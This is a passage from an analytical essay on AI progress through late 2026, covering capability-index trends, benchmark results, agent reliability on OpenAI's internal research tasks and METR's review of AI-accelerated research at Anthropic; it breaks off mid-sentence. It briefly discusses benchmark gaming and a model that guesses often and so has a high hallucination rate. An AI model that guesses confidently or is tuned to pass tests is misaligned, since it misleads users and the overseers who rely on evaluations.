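Every model in the table is within about two points of the line, so the faster pace of 2024 had continued through September. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174, according to Globaia, a site that republishes the index, compared with a projection of 168 for that week. But Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds models and tests, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 in the meantime, although the model hadn't changed. Recalculation may therefore account for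 about half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend, and the rest is within the normal scatter.

The scale is fixed at two points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so recalculation can't distort a comparison between them. The record rose by 20 points between their releases in June 2024 and August 2025, a period of just under 14 months, or about 18 points a year. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 it rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Recent scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the two rates are indistinguishable. Progress has been fast and about steady since 2024, and one more release as strong as Fable 5.2 would make a second acceleration much more likely.

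No ECI score marks the arrival of AGI, so the trend can't be converted directly into a date. If the linear trend continues, scores would rise about five points by March 2027, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Few people would consider that gap as large as the one between an ordinary model and one that matches a Nobel laureate.

### Four tests

Scores on individual tests have risen more sharply than the index. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the gain comes from tools such as a web browser, which Fable 5.2 could use and the January 2025 models could not.

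Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10% on Tier 4, and that Fable 5 had reached 88% by June 2026. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put GPT-6 Astra's September score at 97.6%, which leaves almost no room for improvement on Tier 4.

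Terminal Bench 4 measures how well agents do long software jobs through typed commands. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 57%, 53 points more than the Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview of February 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Some of that gain was Google catching up with its rivals, so OpenAI's progress is a better guide to the pace at the frontier. OpenAI's score rose from 37% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 58% with GPT-6 Astra two months later, according to the software company MindStudio. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score at the end of September, at 64%.

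The ARC-AGI series is unusual because its tasks are easy for people. In March 2025, when ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version, ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. A year later, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a third version made of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People could solve every game, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

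In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which carries the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games.

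| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, January 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Below 10%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Terminal Bench 4 | 4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |

These rises look explosive partly because of how people choose tests. Researchers design new tests that current models fail, and scores climb fastest in the middle of a test's range. Steady progress would therefore produce one steep climb after another. The ECI allows for this and has risen in a nearly straight line.

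### What a high score leaves out

A model can do well on a test because it saw the questions, or very similar ones, during training. To reduce this risk, ARC Prize reports record scores only on tasks it doesn't publish (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Developers can still train on large numbers of similar tasks, which can raise a score without making the model better at much else. Epoch AI warns that this can inflate the ECI too, and that developers of openly available models seem to do it more.

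Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's software. With that software, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", so remembering its earlier work apparently helped much more than thinking longer. The 99.9% is fair evidence of what a customer could get from the product. But as MindStudio points out, OpenAI's launch chart compared that score with older models' scores under the standard conditions. On a like-for-like basis, scores have risen from 0.5% to 62.7% since March, which is still an enormous gain for less than six months.

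Models with equal scores can also have very different weaknesses and so suit different uses. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's combined index in September. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and Argon 50%. But Astra's hallucination rate was 51% to Argon's 15%, because it guessed much more often on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

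ARC Prize has maintained since it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks. They do require a player to learn during the game, an ability that critics such as Patel thought models were missing. But success in these games has not carried over to every task. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game and found that AI struggled to improve by playing it repeatedly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard for an employee.

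### Perplexity as a yardstick

One way to avoid saturation is to measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Perplexity does this:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI suggested this measure in November 2026 for its proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people.

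Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limits based on perplexity would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text.

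Kaplan has a commercial interest in how any such limit works, but the objection is a good one. The ECI began rising faster at about the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, so perplexity might have missed much of the most important change in the trend since GPT-4. Gaming is a worry mainly if the measure becomes a legal or agreed limit, because a developer could then make its model worse at predicting obscure text without reducing its useful skills. Perplexity is still useful as a private check on progress in the first stage of training.

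### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are a better test of the strongest models because nobody can have trained a model on the answers, and harder problems remain. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

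The results in November were more important. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI also released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

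A year earlier, the best models failed most of FrontierMath's hardest problems, even though those problems had known answers. These results are therefore strong evidence against a slowdown, and they show substantial progress toward one part of Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, Nobel-level intellect in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about the other disciplines. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model made progress on about one in eleven. That success rate is excellent when wrong proofs are easy to discard, but it would be useless for a lawyer or a surgeon, whose mistakes do serious harm and are often discovered late.

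Progress has also been uneven between mathematics and software, though work in both is easy to check. Epoch AI calculates a separate index score for each. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics at its launch but scored 164 in software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. If ability doesn't carry over evenly even from mathematics to programming, a famous proof is weak evidence of ability in management or medicine.

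### The GPT-5 launch

In August 2025 many people thought that AI progress was running out. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 that year, 29 months after GPT-4, and the name alone raised expectations because each earlier number had stood for a huge improvement. The forecaster Peter Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that GPT-3 was the first of the series to be really useful and that GPT-4 did very well on a bar exam. OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 had then surprised even people who followed the field closely.

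But OpenAI had already released most of the progress since GPT-4 in earlier models. On the ECI, GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4 but only three points above o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. Wildeford called the release "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people" because it was a modest upgrade for people who had been paying for o3, while free users who had used only GPT-4o got about 21 points of progress in one day.

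Many complaints had little to do with intelligence. GPT-5 was a system of faster and slower models, with a router that chose which one answered each question. The router failed for part of the first day, which made the answers seem much worse than they should have been. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, whose warmer manner many people liked, but restored it for paying customers after users protested.

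Others concluded that the whole approach was failing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Their view was more reasonable then than it looks now. GPT-5 Pro, which held the record two months later, was two points below the trend, the largest shortfall of any model in the table above.

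A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested a less gloomy explanation for why GPT-5 was only a modest advance. OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model possible, put pressure on Anthropic's prices and avoid alarming the public. Nobody outside OpenAI could verify these motives, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to release a cheap model rather than the best one it can build. Matching an expensive model's performance at a lower cost is also progress.

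Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought a sudden jump was possible in 2025. When it didn't come, he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. His post was subtitled "AGI before 2029 now seems substantially less likely". He later explained that GPT-5 was mostly the occasion for the change rather than the reason for it.

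Greenblatt's update fit the evidence much better than the talk of a wall did, but it was still too cautious. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have taken them from GPT-5's two to four hours to about 13 to 26 hours by November 2026. METR's latest figures are reportedly near 40 hours. Redwood Research has since raised its probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%, slightly above Greenblatt's starting estimate. The ECI rose about as quickly in the 15 months after GPT-5 as in the year before it.

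### How people received the 2026 models

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received a far warmer welcome than GPT-5 had. Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra was the AI research intern he had wanted. After extensive use, the newsletter's own testers counted Astra among the first models to be fully capable AI engineers. Yet Astra's ECI score was only two points above the previous record, held by Fable 5.1, whereas GPT-5 had beaten the record before it by two and a half.

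Two capability gains of about the same size produced opposite reactions, so the reaction to a launch is a poor measure of progress. In 2025 people were comparing GPT-5 with expectations that had built up for more than two years. By 2026 they were used to a new release every few weeks. OpenAI had also spent weeks showing Astra's mathematics results and explaining why it needed stronger safeguards, according to *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, a newsletter review.

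Detailed reports from users are more informative, particularly when they go against the user's own preferences. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026), a developer whose whole system ran on Claude found Astra a generation ahead at operating his computer. The newsletter reviewers liked Astra's writing and design but found Fable 5.1 better at building complicated apps. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) later ranked the updated GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but still described it as bad at software engineering. These judgments were made separately and fit Astra's lower ECI score for software, so the weakness is probably real.

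Claude Fable 5.2 produced a larger gain, about five points over Astra on the recalculated index, but many users would hardly notice it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found the model no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but much better for difficult, complex or long tasks. Its benchmark gains were similarly uneven, small on some tests and large on one of freelance projects. Everyday requests, such as writing an email, no longer distinguish the newest models because earlier ones already handle them well.

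Cost affects opinions as well. Anthropic cut the price of Fable 5.2 and made it up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. Even so, O'Shei (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that its top score on Artificial Analysis's index took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. A customer could reasonably choose another model because of that time or expense, but the choice wouldn't be evidence about whether AI can do the task. Such choices matter more for forecasts of how fast businesses will adopt AI, and they matter for Legg's and Hassabis's dates only if costs stay high until then.

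The review most relevant to those dates is *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* by Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania. He defined AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. The model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors. Mollick's definition excludes most whole jobs, since they involve other people and the physical world. Even so, this judgment from an experienced tester is modest evidence for Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, since minimal AGI requires only the abilities of a typical person.

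## Reliability in real work

METR's tests put the 50% horizon of the newest models at about a work week, but OpenAI's data on its own research point to about two hours. Unlike a lot of ordinary work, METR's tasks are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", as the newsletter Understanding AI puts it. How much this gap delays AGI depends on what causes it and whether it is closing.

### How errors add up

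Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and nobody repairs its mistakes. The whole job then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it will finish the 100-step job 90% of the time.

In this model, the length of job an agent can handle depends on its error rate, *e* = 1 − *p*. When *e* is small, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 0.69 ÷ *e* steps and an 80% chance of finishing one of about 0.22 ÷ *e* steps. Halving the error rate doubles both lengths, so a modest gain in accuracy can look like a large increase in ability.

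Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share *c* of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from *e* to *e* × (1 − *c*). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine errors in ten does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none. In programming, *c* can be high because the agent can run the tests and try again if they fail, whereas a badly chosen research question produces no error message. The same agent might therefore manage very long programming jobs and fail at much shorter jobs elsewhere, even if it makes mistakes equally often in both.

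Real jobs also mix easy steps with hard ones. The essay *On Jaggedness* argues that an agent can't work independently if it is much worse than people at any one step in a sequence. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time and an eleventh right half the time, it completes the whole job 45% of the time. Perfecting the ten easy steps would raise that only to 50%.

### OpenAI's research tasks

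The best public data on agents in real work come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026. The company took tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents and estimated how long a person would need for each, and how often the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of task length.

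| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These were real assignments, so they hadn't been chosen for automatic grading. But the human times and success rates are both estimates. OpenAI also used an updated method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise isn't a measure of model improvement alone.

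Agents succeeded on longer tasks more often than they would have if errors simply compounded. Tasks in the second range are about twice as long as those in the first, so compounding would have made October's success rate on them about 0.46², or 21%. The actual rate was 35%. For March, the expected rate was about 5% and the actual rate was 13%. Either the agents were repairing many of their mistakes, or success depended less on a task's length than on its type.

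Success rates varied by kind of task. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for users). If a project needed one task of each kind, and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete it unaided about one time in five.

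METR's S-shaped curve can convert these success rates into time horizons. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for the two ranges, the October figures give a 50% horizon of about two hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% result is much less certain, because each curve is based on two data points and 16 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in either range. If it is right, OpenAI's agents can now do more of the hard tasks but haven't become much more reliable on the easy ones.

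If every step carried the same small risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but it is about a fifth on METR's tasks and about an eighth in OpenAI's October figures. So a lot of the failures probably come from particular kinds of task that agents are bad at, and developers might fix those one at a time.

Human help makes a large difference. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that, in OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed an intervention in October. If so, agents with some help finished at least 70% of these tasks, twice their unassisted rate. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI allows some of this help, since the system can ask for clarification where a capable employee would, but it wouldn't allow a researcher to rescue a failing attempt.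 OpenAI counts both clarifications and rescues as interventions, so its success rates are a slightly harsher test than the definition.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take the researcher three hours, checks the result and redoes the work if it is wrong. With a 46% success rate, the researcher saves time on average if checking takes less than 46% of three hours, or about 80 minutes. If checking takes 15 minutes, the researcher spends an average of just under two hours per task. If checking takes two hours, using the agent takes longer on average than doing the task without it.

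This may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents so highly. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. But OpenAI also says that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

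### Google's figures for Gemini 4 Argon

Google's data support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that "humans remain involved", and it found no significant acceleration of the whole process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

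That 88% may include changes that the agent could have made alone but a programmer steered out of habit or because they were important, so it is not a failure rate. Task success is a better comparison with OpenAI. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from the data Google published with Gemini 4 Argon.

### Naam's comparison

Naam compared these internal results with forecasts based on benchmarks. He used ECI scores to project METR's time horizons and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026. His central estimate for OpenAI's real research tasks comes to about 12 minutes. Faisal reports an adjusted figure of 16 minutes, which matches the estimate from OpenAI's two October success rates.

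| Forecast of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI projection for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI projection for the best models on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either kind of forecast predicts, so the gap was widening.

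OpenAI accepts part of this. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI's models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, though people disagree about what the difference means. Naam has since added a response to critics who object that the ECI may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some tasks may be impossible.

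The objection to the ECI somewhat weakens the case for the largest ratios. GPT-6 Astra, released later in September, scored slightly higher on the ECI than any earlier model. Yet METR's work-week figure for Astra implies an 80% horizon of about seven hours on benchmark tasks, roughly a quarter of what Naam's projection gives for weaker models. The 133-fold gap is therefore partly due to an error in the projection. Naam's comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't use the ECI, but it relies on another forecast instead.

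The 33-fold gap is more reliable because it comes from comparing each company's results with a projection for the same models. It also implies a benchmark horizon of about seven to nine hours, close to METR's result of seven hours. Dividing METR's result by 12 to 16 minutes gives a similar gap, of 26 to 35 times.

Impossible tasks could explain some of the remaining gap. Researchers sometimes ask for a result that the data can't support, or for a fix to a bug that is in somebody else's system. If more than a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed less than 80% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. If exactly a fifth were impossible, leaving them out of OpenAI's October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, and cut the gap with METR's tasks from 26-fold to about tenfold.

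Another objection is that staff delegate harder tasks as models improve. A two-hour task in October may have been harder than a two-hour task in March, in which case OpenAI's figures understate agents' progress. But researchers may also have learned which tasks agents are good at, which would make the figures overstate progress, and nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger. Whichever it was, delegation probably makes agents look better than they are. Researchers have little reason to hand over tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the success rate across all of OpenAI's research is probably below 46%.

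Anthropic's agents might be more reliable than OpenAI's or Google's, but Naam says Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle the question for outsiders, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

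Anthropic's published evidence doesn't suggest a lead big enough to close the gap. By the company's own index, the share of its AI research that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. But "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Fable 5.2's lead over Astra on the ECI corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, while closing a 26-fold gap would take nearly five.

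A difference in whose time is measured may matter more than any of these explanations. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know its code. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. If the same held at OpenAI, a task that takes one of its researchers 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Together with a moderate share of impossible tasks, this could explain the whole gap.

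Errors in human times explain much less, since the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated is far smaller than the 26-fold difference. But internal horizons of 9, 12 or 16 minutes all fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If OpenAI's tasks behave similarly, a small gain in reliability could push the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to half an hour or more, and its slow growth since June would mean less than it seems to.

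So Naam is right that a 40-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a company can leave an agent alone with a week of its staff's work. His claim that AI is improving much more slowly than the charts imply is weaker, because it depends on the 80% success standard. At 50% success, OpenAI's horizon grew about 2.6-fold from March to October. That is still fast, though slower than the 3.8-fold rise that a 3.6-month doubling time would have produced. The growth also started from a much lower level, which weakens the case for dates in 2027 and early 2028 most, because they leave the least time to catch up.

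### Tasks that call for judgment

In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR tested models on work that a computer can't grade. One task was to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

The models had improved, though. METR described designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best had been "clearly below the bar". That is substantial progress for one year, but METR found no use for any of the designs, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. The progress therefore gives little indication of when models will produce designs worth using. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more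 creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

In another of METR's tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, one of five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). According to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), each item pairs a short text defending a position, on a subject such as ethics, decision theory or AI safety, with a critique of it. Human experts rated 951 critiques on qualities such as how central the point it attacked was to the argument, how much the critique weakened it and whether its claims were correct.

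A model reads the same texts and gives its own ratings between 0 and 1, and it loses points for differing from the human rater. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the weights. For a clear critique, the difference in overall rating has a weight of one half, and the difference in centrality multiplied by strength has a weight of one fifth. Lesser qualities, such as how much of the critique is beside the point, share the remaining weight. If the human rates a critique 0.3 overall and the model rates it 0.7 but agrees on everything else, the penalty is 0.2. When the human finds a critique unclear, only the overall rating and clarity count.

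This method scores a model's judgment by how well it agrees with particular people. Philosophers disagree about which objections are good, so a model with sound but unusual views would score badly. Scores on the dataset rose with models' general ability, which suggests that better models will close the gap. But letting a model reason at length before answering typically didn't help. Long reasoning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, so judgment of this kind may improve more slowly.

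Research in the social sciences shows a similar split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In January, Hall thought it was a very big deal that AI could carry out a contained empirical study, from collecting the data to writing up the results, but by November the same task seemed almost trivial.

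Hall and Myers also cite research finding that AI's taste in choosing experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. These findings are compatible. A good experiment on a given problem soon produces a better result, so developers can measure this skill and train for it, but it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking. OpenAI's researchers also criticized their own agents' research judgment and the "AI slop" the agents produced, though one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

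The ability to choose a research program matters most for the AGI dates with the strictest definitions. Most people seldom have to choose one, so a system could satisfy Legg's definition of minimal AGI and still be bad at it. Hassabis's Einstein Test requires this ability, and so does much of the Nobel-level work in Anthropic's definition. OpenAI's automated researcher falls in between, because a human supervisor could choose the questions and leave the studies to the system.

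### The same task many times

An employer also needs to know whether an agent that did a job well once will do it well again. Developers rarely publish figures for this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model was asked to cut loading times across every page of a web app and succeeded 39 times out of 40. The previous model, Claude Opus 5, made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved.

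That is an impressive result, but 40 attempts are too few to establish high reliability. With 39 successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to almost 100%. The model would complete ten such jobs in a row 78% of the time at the observed rate of 97.5%, but only about a quarter of the time at 87%. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which is practical for a task that takes minutes but not for one that takes days.

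If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time would succeed at least once in three tries 84% of the time. The gain from retrying would be much smaller if OpenAI's tasks resemble METR's, where attempts usually all succeed or all fail. Someone also has to identify the successful attempt, which is difficult in the same kinds of work where agents miss their own errors.

When an agent consistently fails at the same kinds of task, its failures are at least predictable. OpenAI's agents are already fairly dependable at watching training runs, so a company could give them that job while people write the inference code. If an agent had the same average success rate but failed at random, somebody would need to check everything it did.

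### From tasks to jobs

Even in software, where tests work best, passing them doesn't mean the work is acceptable. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* links to a March 2026 note reporting that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the project. Maintainers care about more than whether the code runs, because they will have to read and change it for years.

The same difference appears in office work. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx's professional tasks but fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's trial at Epoch AI. Epoch AI is a single small research organization with unusually demanding work, so the result may not apply to a typical office. But the developers' definitions of AGI require something closer to being good enough to hire, which is a much higher standard than ranking first among models.

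Some very long jobs already suit AI. Anthropic reports that one early tester used Claude Opus 5.5 to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Even one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 lines would have left 68 faults in the new program. Such a job is feasible because the agent can compare the new program with the old one and repair the differences.

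Companies can also change the work to fit the agent. *On Jaggedness* argues that as long as AI's worst performance is below human level, companies may have large economic incentives to make jobs less messy and easier to divide, and to build new sequences of tasks in which AI is good at every step. A company that did this could automate a lot of work with agents no more reliable than today's. AI could then do a large share of paid work before it met any developer's definition of AGI, because those definitions describe a system that can do the jobs people have now.

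## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI agents can speed up researchers even when they are unreliable, and the AGI dates in 2027 and 2028 depend heavily on how much they do. The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic, which has kept most of that evidence secret.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. In May, METR (2026) had said the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's case that Claude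 Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. If the pace stayed at double the old rate, the four months from November 2026 to March 2027 would bring as much progress as eight months did before. The 19 months from November 2026 to mid-2028, the later end of Amodei's range, would bring as much as a little over three years did.

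The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that one of the most useful dates for each model was the day most employees could start using it, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for errors in the models' scores but not for the choice of method. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

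Unreleased models matter a great deal to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer internal models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 and make a lasting change look more likely.

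But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic was also catching up with OpenAI and Google, which held the public ECI record from August 2025 until Claude Fable 5 took it in June 2026. A company that overtakes its rivals must improve faster than they do. The public record has risen at a nearly steady rate since 2024. Anthropic's speed-up is probably real, but much of it may have gone into closing the gap with its rivals.

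### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the same multiplier that the AI Futures Project used in November when it moved its forecasts earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

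The interviews suggest how AI could help so much without doing research on its own. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

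Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

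The commercial reason for secrecy is believable, since a useful training method loses much of its value once competitors know it. But outsiders have to take METR's judgment partly on trust.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a further reason to care about the exact number. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches this threshold when two conditions hold:

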